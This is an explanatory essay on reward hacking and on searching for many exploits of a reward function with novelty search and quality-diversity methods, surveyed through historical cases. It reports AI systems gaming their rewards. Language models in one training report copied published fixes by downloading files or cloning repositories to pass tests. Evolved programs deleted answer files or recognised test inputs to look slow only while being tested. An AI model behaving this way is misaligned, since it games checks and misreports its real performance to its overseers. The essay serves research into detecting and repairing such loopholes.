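# Searching for many different exploits of a reward function with novelty search, MAP-Elites and evolving populations

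## Why look for more than one exploit of a reward function

A reward function is a rule that scores a behaviour or an output. An optimizer is a program that keeps changing the behaviour or output to raise that score. Engineers use the two together to train game-playing agents and robots, and to finish training language models. The true objective is what the designers want. They can seldom write it down in a way a computer can check thousands of times an hour, so they use the reward function as a substitute, usually an imperfect one. An exploit is a behaviour or output that scores high on the reward function but fails the true objective, and a loophole is the flaw that allows it. Researchers call this phenomenon reward hacking.

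A reward function usually has more than one loophole, but an ordinary optimizer tends to return only the exploit with the highest reward. Novelty search and MAP-Elites are the best-known members of a family of methods that instead search for many different solutions and store them in a collection called an archive. These methods grew out of computer simulations of evolution. Researchers have recently applied them to reward functions, hoping to list the exploits before they appear in training.

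In a footnote to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) used a cleaning agent to describe the basic problem. If the agent is scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean that up. The designers would rather measure how clean the floor is, but weighing dirt is easier. Skalse and colleagues formalized the problem in 2022. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it, a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can lower the true reward, and most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions.

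### A cleaning robot with four exploits

Take an invented robot whose reward function pays it for dust passing a sensor at the mouth of its bin. The true objective is a clean floor. Over a day, five behaviours are open to it:

- Cleaning the floor honestly scores 50.
- Dumping dust on one spot and collecting it again, over and over, scores 100.
- Shaking the sensor, so that it registers the same dust many times, scores 90.
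- Swapping in a bin that is already full scores 80.
- Pushing dust past the sensor without collecting it scores 70.

The last four are exploits, and each scores higher than honest work. This is common. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome.

An evolutionary algorithm would train the robot by starting with a population of, say, a hundred random control programs and scoring each one. It then copies some of them with small random changes (mutation), scores the copies, and keeps the better programs while dropping the worse (selection). After many rounds, the population consists of programs that score well. Evolutionary researchers call the scoring function a fitness function, but it does the same job as a reward function. Reinforcement learning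 adjusts a single policy, a set of probabilities over what to do next, by trial and error, making actions that led to high reward more probable. Both are normally single-objective searches, meaning they keep only what scores highest on one number. If either one optimized the robot's reward perfectly, it would end with dumping and re-collecting. The other three exploits may well have appeared along the way, but the search would have dropped them because they scored lower.

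### Why the winner takes over

One might expect several exploits to survive if they paid equally well. Mostly they don't.

*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews a proof of this on a toy problem called TwoMax. The candidates are strings of *n* bits, and a string's score is its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger. So there are two equally high peaks, all ones and all zeros. The algorithm picks a parent at random, flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the worst member with the child if the child is at least as good. Suppose the all-zeros string turns up first. For long strings, about 37 percent of the attempts that start from it copy it unchanged, and the copies soon replace everything on the other slope. From then on the algorithm can reach all ones only by flipping every bit at once, which for strings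 of 30 bits has a chance of about one in 2 × 10⁴⁴. Unless the population is large relative to the string length, the algorithm almost certainly never holds both peaks.

Reinforcement learning has no population to crowd, yet it narrows in a similar way. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a stripped-down learner that picks outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and earns a fixed reward for it. The outcome's advantage, *a*ᵢ, is its reward minus the learner's current average. If training follows the gradient exactly, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

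d/dt log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

The push behind each outcome is its advantage multiplied by how often the learner already picks it, so a small early lead feeds itself. Suppose shaking the sensor also paid 100, and an early policy shook the sensor 30 percent of the time, dumped dust 20 percent and cleaned honestly the other half. The average reward is 75 and both tricks have an advantage of 25, but the pushes are 7.5 and 5. Shaking pulls ahead although it pays no better. (The drift slows as honest cleaning drops out of the mix, because the advantages shrink with it.)

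The same arithmetic can favour the lower-scoring exploit. With the real scores, if the early policy dumps dust 1 percent of the time, shakes the sensor 30 percent and cleans 69 percent, the average score is 62.5. Dumping then gets a push of 0.375 and shaking gets 8.25. In a run of ordinary length the robot may well settle on shaking, and its designers would not see the highest-scoring exploit. The exploit they find depends on the starting policy as well as on the scores.

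### Running it again

The obvious way to find more exploits is to repeat the search with a new random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Sometimes this is enough. On TwoMax, each fresh start is equally likely to end on either peak, so twenty separate runs would miss one of the two only about twice in a million tries. But that depends on the starting points splitting evenly. If one start in a hundred leads to a given exploit, twenty runs miss it 82 percent of the time. And if the optimizer can reach the highest-scoring exploit from any start, every seed returns that same exploit, so a better optimizer makes repetition less informative. In practice, repeated runs can find very few strategies. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) reports only two scoring strategies from 20 ordinary runs of an ice-hockey agent.

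Language models show something close to this, though the best measurements concern correct answers rather than exploits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with many correct answers, all given the same reward, and a program that identifies which answer a model gave. Reinforcement learning narrowed the range of correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons on one small model. Sampling a strong model repeatedly added little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and solved them every time, but the eight attempts at a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On programming problems with several hundred valid answers, about five hundred attempts produced between one and four different ones.

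These were repeated samples from one trained model, which is a weaker kind of repetition than training a new model each time. Different models converged on different answers, and the combined answers of two models covered more than either model's did alone. So a team that wants variety from ordinary search should probably vary the model as well as the seed.

### Finding and patching, one exploit at a time

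Developers usually train, look at the result, close the loophole and train again. If the optimizer were perfect and the patches worked, the cleaning robot's history would be as follows.

| Training run | What the run returns | Score | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dumping and re-collecting dust | 100 | No pay for a spot just cleaned |
| 2 | Shaking the sensor | 90 | Ignore readings while the sensor vibrates |
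| 3 | Swapping in a full bin | 80 | Lock the bin |
| 4 | Pushing dust past the sensor | 70 | No pay while the suction is off |
| 5 | Honest cleaning | 50 | None |

Finding the four exploits takes five training runs, because a last run is needed to check that no exploit earning more than 50 remains. With three seeds per round, it would take fifteen. The rounds can't run in parallel, since each needs the previous patch, and someone has to watch the robot after every round. This process would also never find an exploit that earns 40, which would matter in a nearly spotless house, where honest cleaning might earn only 30.

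Real cases are less clear-cut. Dharna and colleagues retell the hide-and-seek experiment of Baker and colleagues (2020), in which two teams of simulated agents played against each other. The hiders first won by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalised leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes by exploiting a quirk in how the simulator applied forces, and the hiders learned to shove ramps out through the new walls. Competition between the teams also drove the search for new tricks, so the patch does not fully explain these later exploits. The same collection includes two exploits from one StarCraft II training environment. In one, agents rewarded for damage let enemy shields regrow so that they could damage them again, much like the robot with its dust. In the other, agents ran out of the area they controlled,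 which handed their units to the game's competent built-in player. It is unclear from the accounts which exploit came first, so the pair is better evidence that one environment can have several loopholes than that a patch leads to the next exploit.

The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a family of language models on software repair, where passing the tests earns the reward. The models found several ways to copy the published fix instead of earning the reward. They installed a newer release of the package, downloaded the corrected file, cloned the project's repository or looked up the original bug ticket. The developers had a separate "hack agent" probe the training environments, fixed the exploits it found, and ran it again. It found many exploits that nobody had seen in training, and more with each repeat, so the developers continued until it could no longer succeed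 in any environment. They kept auditing after that because training might still discover shortcuts the screening had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of the logged attempts in the final run, so repeated probing and fixing can greatly reduce reward hacking.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated the loop. They turned sets of rules, such as drug-patent law and airline ticket contracts, into simulated environments and trained a language model to score well in them. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every loophole the model had exploited and added it to the rules. In five environments run for 100 rounds, the best scores mostly levelled off early, while the number of loopholes kept rising to the end. Some of the later loopholes may be variations of the same exploit. Many patches changed the wording of the rules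 without blocking the underlying mechanism, and later strategies used the same mechanism while complying with the new text. Similarly, if the robot were banned from re-collecting dust from one spot, it could use the spot next to it.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) likens the pattern to whack-a-mole, since each fix tends to bring new gaming in some respect that nobody had monitored. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that once the policy produced by a particular repair-and-retrain loop stops changing, it does at least as well as a chosen reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the repaired reward function agrees with the collected preferences between behaviours. This result provides a useful stopping rule, but it only compares two policies and doesn't show what other exploits the repaired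 reward function would still reward.

The better reason to see several exploits together is that they can share a cause. The robot's designers wrote four narrow patches. If they had seen all four exploits at the start, they might have noticed that rewarding the net gain in the bin's weight would prevent three of them, leaving only the swapped bin. However, a long list may include many exploits that no training run would ever reach, and these do little harm to training.

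### What the evidence has to settle

A fair test of whether a diversity search finds exploits that repeated ordinary search misses gives both the same budget and lets the ordinary search use new seeds, other models and patches. The difference between them may be small. Liu and colleagues checked their results against amendments that regulators had made to 32 sets of rules. Reinforcement learning with patches recovered 61 percent of the amendments on average, while the untrained model, sampled the same number of times in a single pass without patches, recovered 54 percent.

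A long list of exploits does not show that few remain. In that same test, the best method missed 39 percent of the known loopholes, and the answer key held only those that regulators had already noticed. Fuchs and colleagues warn that an exploit's absence from a later run does not show that an attempted fix worked, because separate runs find different exploits anyway. Supporting a claim about the exploits not found requires an independent way to tell what the search could have found, such as planting loopholes in advance or running a second search that works differently.

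## Loopholes found by accident in artificial evolution, 1994–2018

Researchers found the first large set of exploits by accident. From the 1990s on, people who used evolutionary algorithms to design simulated animals, robots and programs kept getting useless results that scored very well. They usually fixed the fault, reran the experiment and published only the final version, so accounts of the exploits spread by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues collected many of them in a 2018 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2020. The loopholes lay in the measure itself, the simulator that computed it, the test data or the test procedure.

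### Flaws in the measure

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small networks that drove their joints. For walking, the reward was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that Sims hoped for legs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims closed the loophole by first running the simulation with the muscles off and no friction until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so that any collapse happened before the clock started.

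Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping in a different simulator. The first reward was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally one produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the reward to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. Krcah watched these creatures and saw that they were a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole, which was the block being scored, into the air. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part, whichever part that was at the time. Both the tower and the falling pole would score badly on that measure, because each always has some part on or near the ground.

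Other rewards left out requirements that no expert would have thought to write down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat two supposedly optimal families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's group tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate layout with a standard criterion from geology. The best-scoring layouts were jumbled piles of polyhedral rocks, which a specialist immediately rejected.

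GenProg repairs faulty programs by making altered copies of their code and favouring those that pass more tests, so the test suite serves as its reward function. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues) describes tests that trigger the bug and tests that encode what the program must still do. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, reports in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that adding tests gave a better repair.

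### Bugs in the simulator

Even a sensible measure fails if the program that computes it is wrong. Sims rewarded swimming creatures for speed. The simulator moved forward in short time steps and at first used Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each step. That works for ordinary motion, but in fast motion the errors accumulated and gave the creatures free energy, so they could swim at high speed by rapidly twitching small body parts. By the time Sims published the work, the simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. The jumping creatures exploited a different bug, which threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Once Sims had patched these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

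Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots built from small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them out. The repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and slide quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the time step was calculated.

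In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the pressure on the drums. In the published experiment, described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), a program received penalties for stopping the aircraft in the wrong place and for putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so a perfect program scored zero. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but near-perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

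Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and so began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store and overflowed to zero. Zero force meant no strain, so the programs received perfect scores. In the experiment Feldt published the next year, the best of 80 programs still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, which suggests that the overflow no longer produced perfect scores. Feldt warned there that an error in the evaluation environment affects every program evaluated in it.

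Physicists working with William Punch supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of the atoms, in the hope of finding a new molecule shaped something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The lowest-energy arrangement put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next run found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

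Some of the later examples come from computer games. In NERO, a game in which players train robots, a bug in the game engine let the robots evolve a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls, and the developers had to fix it. The best-known case is the arcade game Q\*bert, whose character hops between platforms to complete a level. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a neural network to play it, using the game's score as the reward. In each round, their simple algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of one network, let each copy play the game, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

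An evolution strategy trained to play the Atari game Q*bert found two bugs. In one, which players already knew about, the character lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awards points for the dead enemy but does not take away a life, so the character can do this repeatedly. The other bug was new. After a particular sequence of moves completes the first level, the game fails to advance, the platforms blink, and the score climbs rapidly while the character moves around. This raised the best score by a learning program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The same trained network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which differed only in their opening moments, so a team that had watched just a few games might have missed it.

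### Patterns and gaps in the test data

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. They reassigned the objects at random in each generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. Yet networks with almost no connections did very well while ignoring most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Randomizing the order removed the exploit.

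In an early trial, GenProg's task was to repair a small web server whose handling of POST requests, which send data to the server, let an attacker take control of it. The five tests of normal behaviour covered only actions such as fetching pages and left POST requests untested, so GenProg deleted the code for them. According to Weimer, adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

### Interfering with the test

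Some programs scored well by changing the conditions of the test. In one GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without those files the scoring code gave every program in the population a perfect score, so all the perfect scores came from a single exploit.

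In another project, the experimenters limited processor time to catch programs that ran forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. When GenProg repaired the programming language PHP, two pieces of testing software encoded crashes differently, so a program that always crashed counted as having passed. These cases led Weimer to suggest asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test. Asking this takes almost no effort and requires no search.

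In a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student entry, an evolved player, opened with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs that enlarged their stored board to include the move ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. There was no explicit reward function, but organisms that copied faster became more numerous. To study a different effect, Ofria needed to stop copying speed from improving. The system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when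 they received those inputs. They passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but speeds kept rising because organisms now performed, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during its test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting, as it ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

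### What happened after a patch

Krcah, Punch and Ofria each closed one loophole and then met another exploit, and theirs are the earliest examples of the whack-a-mole pattern. In Punch's and Ofria's cases, though, a search that kept several kinds of solution might have revealed the second problem before anyone patched the first. Punch's second impossible arrangement was probably already available in the original model, but atoms piled on one point scored better. Organisms that performed their tasks at random could have survived Ofria's first test some of the time, but those that recognized the test inputs passed more reliably.

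Krcah's patch created a new loophole. Under the first measure, a falling pole got no reward for swinging its foot into the air and would have looked like another tall tower. No search of the original reward function could have revealed that the falling pole would exploit the replacement.

In most of these cases, one fix was enough, such as randomizing the order of food and poison or adding the sixth test for the web server. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the reward or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all the GenProg cases they describe. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe GenProg as proof that a program could automatically produce useful patches for real bugs. So a reward function with several known loopholes can still be good enough to use if somebody checks the results.

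### How common were such loopholes?

The collection cannot be used to estimate how many reward functions have loopholes. Its organizers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. They describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection, and the people behind each chosen submission became co-authors. Researchers without a good story had little reason to reply, and nobody counted the experiments that ended without an exploit.

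The stories show that exploits appeared in unrelated laboratories, in very different software, over more than twenty years. They are first-hand, which matters because such episodes rarely appear in published papers. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between the intended and the actual measure is probably the most common way evolution surprises its users. This is a judgement from experience, and they propose a survey of the field as a next step.

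The collection is also biased towards exploits that somebody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good too soon. Krcah saw a tenfold jump, and the GenProg team saw a whole population become perfect at once. An exploit that raised the score by 5 percent and looked roughly right could have gone into a published result without comment. The collection therefore probably overrepresents spectacular exploits, and we can't use it to estimate how many modest ones there were.

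### From an accident to a testing method

Lehman and colleagues trace Feldt's later ideas about using evolution to test software back to his evolved brake controllers, which had in effect tested the simulator. In the published version of the experiment, Feldt instead wanted several programs for the same job that would fail on different landings, so that a majority vote could hide the errors of any one of them. Voting helped only modestly. Failures clustered under certain conditions, such as light aircraft arriving at high speed, and 22 of the 10,000 test landings caused 79 of the 80 programs to fail.

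Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed that developers deliberately evolve many rough programs at the start of a project to learn which inputs are difficult, how hard each requirement is to meet and which requirements conflict. Feldt's 2002 doctoral thesis extended the idea to exploring possible tests, according to the abstract reprinted by Langdon in *Genetic Programming entries for Robert Feldt*. Later researchers counted this work among early contributions to search-based software engineering, which treats tasks such as testing as search problems.

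Evolutionary testing evolves a program's inputs, giving higher scores to those that come closer to making the program fail. A reward function is also a program, with behaviours as its inputs, so searching for exploits is a form of software testing in which each exploit is a failed test case. Exploits are harder to recognize than crashes, which a tester can usually detect automatically. Krcah had to watch the creatures to see that they weren't jumping.

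### Ordinary search found nearly all of them

Almost none of these stories involved diversity search, so they are a weak argument for it. Of the 32 anecdotes, 16 appear under the headings for badly specified rewards and for bugs. Only one of those 16 used a diversity method, MAP-Elites, which found that a robot arm could force open its disabled gripper by striking a box. Ofria's organisms evolved without an explicit reward function, and the other 14 anecdotes came from evolution that selected for a score. Two more diversity searches appear among the harmless surprises: a MAP-Elites run that produced a robot walking on its elbows, and a system that evolved images towards many goals at once.

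The list of 16 exploits is not exact. In one case, a robot arm whose main motor didn't work still reached its target by whipping its elbow round until the whole robot turned, so the search met the objective despite a bug. An evolved circuit listed among the legitimate solutions worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of one chip, which most engineers would call a failure. Reclassifying these cases would hardly change the proportion. The accounts are short, though, and some of the 14 algorithms may have used minor methods for keeping their populations varied that were left out of the accounts.

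Repeated ordinary runs sometimes produced variety as well. Sims writes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that the creatures in his films came from many independent simulations. The same page has a reel of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three training runs on Q\*bert with the same settings, and the final networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. On Seaquest and Enduro, however, most runs settled on similar mediocre strategies.

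Feldt's 80 programs came from five runs at each of 16 settings. Feldt compared the landings on which pairs of programs failed. In 2,400 random comparisons, a program from a different setting was the more dissimilar one 1,534 times, compared with the 1,200 expected if the settings made no difference. But the variety was mostly among the weaker programs. The lowest correlation between two programs' failures was −0.21 across all 80, while no pair among the ten best fell below 0.55. These programs had faults but did not exploit the reward function, so the result may not apply to exploits. If it does, changing the settings would add variety mainly among low scorers, and high-scoring exploits would still tend to be similar.

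The accidents show that a plain search for a higher score can find exploits that experts did not foresee, including two in a single game. None of the accounts describes a diversity search of the same reward function with the same budget, so they don't show how many more exploits one would have found.

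## Novelty search and the idea of selecting for difference, 2008–2011

A search that kept whatever scored higher could have found most of the accidental exploits, but it may not be able to find some others. The cleaning robot has to release its own bin before it can swap in a full one, and without a bin it collects no dust and scores nothing. Programs that can release the bin but can't yet attach another score far below programs that clean normally, so selection removes them before any can evolve the ability to attach a full one.

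Evolutionary researchers call a reward function deceptive when following higher scores leads the search away from the best solutions. The term does not mean that a program is deceiving anybody. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* defines a deceptive problem as one where the search must take harmful intermediate steps to reach the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like the way out but doesn't work, because the wearer has to push them together first.

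### A maze with dead ends near the goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, studied deception with a simulated robot that had 400 time steps to drive through a maze. Its reward was 300 minus its straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. A robot that stopped in a dead end close to the goal scored well, but the only route to the goal first led through places much further away. Robots partway along this route scored worse than those in the dead ends, so a search that selected for high scores discarded them.

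This maze has no exploit, because the robots that score highest do what the designers want. But reaching an exploit can also require passing through low-scoring behaviours. If the optimizer got stuck before reaching it, the designers would see only intended behaviour or a lesser exploit. They might then conclude that the reward function was sound, until a better optimizer or a different starting policy led to the exploit.

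### From an alien face to an algorithm

Stanley got the idea for a remedy from Picbreeder, a platform he had helped build, where users breed images by choosing which ones to mutate and combine. Lehman and colleagues recount that Stanley was breeding variations on an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He soon had a picture of a car. Someone trying to breed a car by always choosing the most car-like image would have had little reason to start from an alien.

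Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, turned this into an algorithm called novelty search. It is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, except that it selects candidates for behaving differently from the others and ignores the reward. It repeats these steps:

1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour as a list of numbers, called a descriptor. In the maze, the descriptor was the robot's final position.
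2. Measure the distance from this descriptor to those of the rest of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Average the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours. The result is the candidate's sparseness, ρ. In the maze, *k* was 15.
4. Choose the candidates with the highest sparseness as parents, and mutate their copies.
5. Add a candidate to the archive permanently if its sparseness is above a threshold. In the maze, the threshold started at 3. It fell by 5 percent if 2,500 evaluations added nothing to the archive and rose by 20 percent if they added more than four candidates. Every candidate also had a 0.1 percent chance of entering at random.

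In symbols, if μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of a behaviour *x*, then

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Suppose that four behaviours lie along a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and that *k* is 2. The nearest neighbours of the behaviour at 10 are 8 and 9 away, so its sparseness is 8.5. The behaviour at 1 has a neighbour 1 away on each side, so its sparseness is 1. The search is therefore more likely to copy the candidate at 10. If its first two children land at 9 and 11, the sparseness at 10 drops to 1, the same as at 1. Each additional copy of a behaviour makes it less likely to be selected under novelty search, whereas on TwoMax copies of the first winner took over the population.

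The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored, which would otherwise count as new once the population had moved on. Distance calculations slow down as the archive grows, but the archive may not need to be large. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 entries, novelty search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs.

### The maze results

Lehman and Stanley used an existing evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections. They ran it with three kinds of selection: by closeness to the goal, by sparseness and at random. They kept the other settings identical and allowed each run up to 250,000 evaluations. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal.

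| Maze | Novelty search | Score-driven search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, while score-driven search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, score-driven search succeeded three times (four according to a later passage of the 2011 paper), which was no better than selecting at random. NEAT already protects unusual network structures from competition, so varied networks alone were not enough to overcome the misleading score.

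Solving the hard maze by repeating the score-driven search would have taken far more evaluations than novelty search, which averaged 35,109 in its successful runs. The score-driven search succeeded in three of 40 runs, so it would need about 13 full runs, or roughly three million evaluations, to solve the maze once. The average scores barely changed after 75,000 evaluations, so stopping each run there might reduce the total to about a million, still more than 25 times novelty search's average. These estimates are rough because they are based on only three successes.

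In a second experiment, the reward was the distance a two-legged robot travelled in 15 seconds. Lehman and Stanley had warned that such a reward can favour robots that fall as far as possible, as Sims's creatures did. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 at best, while those from score-driven search travelled 2.88 metres on average and 6.8 at best. More than 40 percent of the score-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

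### The descriptor decides what counts as different

Lehman and Stanley also tried other descriptors on the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, did not significantly reduce performance. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only the square where the robot finished, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze.

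Using the score as the descriptor worked much less well, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different corridors had the same descriptor if they were equally far from the goal, so the search did not favour one that had entered a promising new corridor.

The same thing could happen with exploits. If the descriptor were the score, two exploits with the same score would count as one behaviour. A descriptor that measured how far the cleaning robot drove would have a similar problem, because the robot can shake its sensor or re-collect a pile of dust without going anywhere. Measuring vibration and the bin's net weight gain would separate these two exploits, but the designers would have to think of measuring them before they knew what the exploits were.

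### Collecting first and scoring afterwards

Novelty search needs little change to look for exploits, though Lehman and Stanley's experiments did not use it that way. A team would run it on the environment and record every candidate's reward without using it for selection. Afterwards, the team would check the high scorers of each kind against the true objective. For the cleaning robot, it might check whether the floor was clean after each kind of behaviour that scored above 50.

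The team should keep a record of every candidate, because the archive alone could miss exploits. Candidates enter the archive for behaving differently from earlier ones, so a program that scores 90 may be left out if it behaves much like an earlier one that scored 10.

Novelty search also doesn't select for higher scores, so the robot might jolt its sensor once, score 12 and never improve on the trick. Lehman and Stanley suggested taking the most promising results and improving them with an ordinary score-driven search. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (Paolo, 2022) introduces SERENE, which automates this by alternating between exploring by novelty and running local searches that increase any reward it has discovered. Paolo designed it for tasks in which rewards are rare, and found that it quickly reached high rewards without exploring less. The same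 local searches could turn the accidental jolt into an exploit that scores 90.

### When most novelty is worthless

Novelty search depends on not wasting evaluations on useless differences. In a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed, robots could drive out across empty ground, where every slightly different direction led to a new final position. They could keep producing novelty without learning to steer round a wall. Novelty search rarely solved this version and did not do significantly better than score-driven search.

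*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), which Stanley co-wrote, reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains" and proposes having a person help guide it. The problem could be severe for a reward function that scores text, since endless different sentences would receive no reward.

A long descriptor does not necessarily create this problem. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) examined descriptors of 50 numbers and found that the robots' behaviours differed from each other much less than random lists of 50 numbers would. The robots could often reach only a small part of the descriptor space, which helps to explain why the search still found solutions. The walls of the enclosed maze limited the robots in a similar way.

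Lehman and Stanley tried another remedy in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011). They wanted a single run to produce many differently shaped creatures that could all move well. They used the simulator in which Krcah's creatures had learned to topple instead of jump, and described each creature by its height, mass and number of active joints. Selecting only for new shapes produced a wide range of bodies that couldn't move effectively. Rewarding distance as well made the creatures move, but the body plans that moved most easily tended to take over.

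Their solution was to let each creature compete only with creatures of similar shape. Its local competition score is the number of its 15 nearest neighbours in shape that travel less far than it does. A tall, light creature that beats 12 of them scores 12, even if every heavy four-legged creature travels further. The algorithm treats this score and novelty as separate goals. It favours creatures that no other creature beats on one goal while at least matching them on the other. (A third goal, which all versions shared, rewarded genetic variety.)

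Lehman and Stanley ran four versions 15 times each. Novelty combined with ordinary competition produced the creatures that travelled furthest. The best creatures from local competition travelled about as far as those from selection for distance alone. Local competition also covered the range of shapes as well as pure novelty search did, and it was the best at finding good movers across it. A typical run with local competition ended with worm-like, one-legged and four-legged movers in the same population, while selecting for distance alone usually ended with one body plan.

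This comes close to what a search for many exploits needs. A robot that earns 90 points by shaking its sensor would compete with other robots that do the same, so robots that earn 100 by dumping dust could not displace it. However, the search is weaker at finding the single highest-scoring exploit. The team also still has to check the results, because the best candidate of its kind may do the task as intended or score too little to matter.

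Novelty search with local competition was an early quality-diversity method. Such methods look for a varied set of candidates that each score high compared with similar ones. In MAP-Elites, the most used of these methods, candidates compete within the cells of a fixed grid. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) removes the grid and instead adjusts each candidate's score to reflect local competition. It outperforms earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

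### What novelty search converges to

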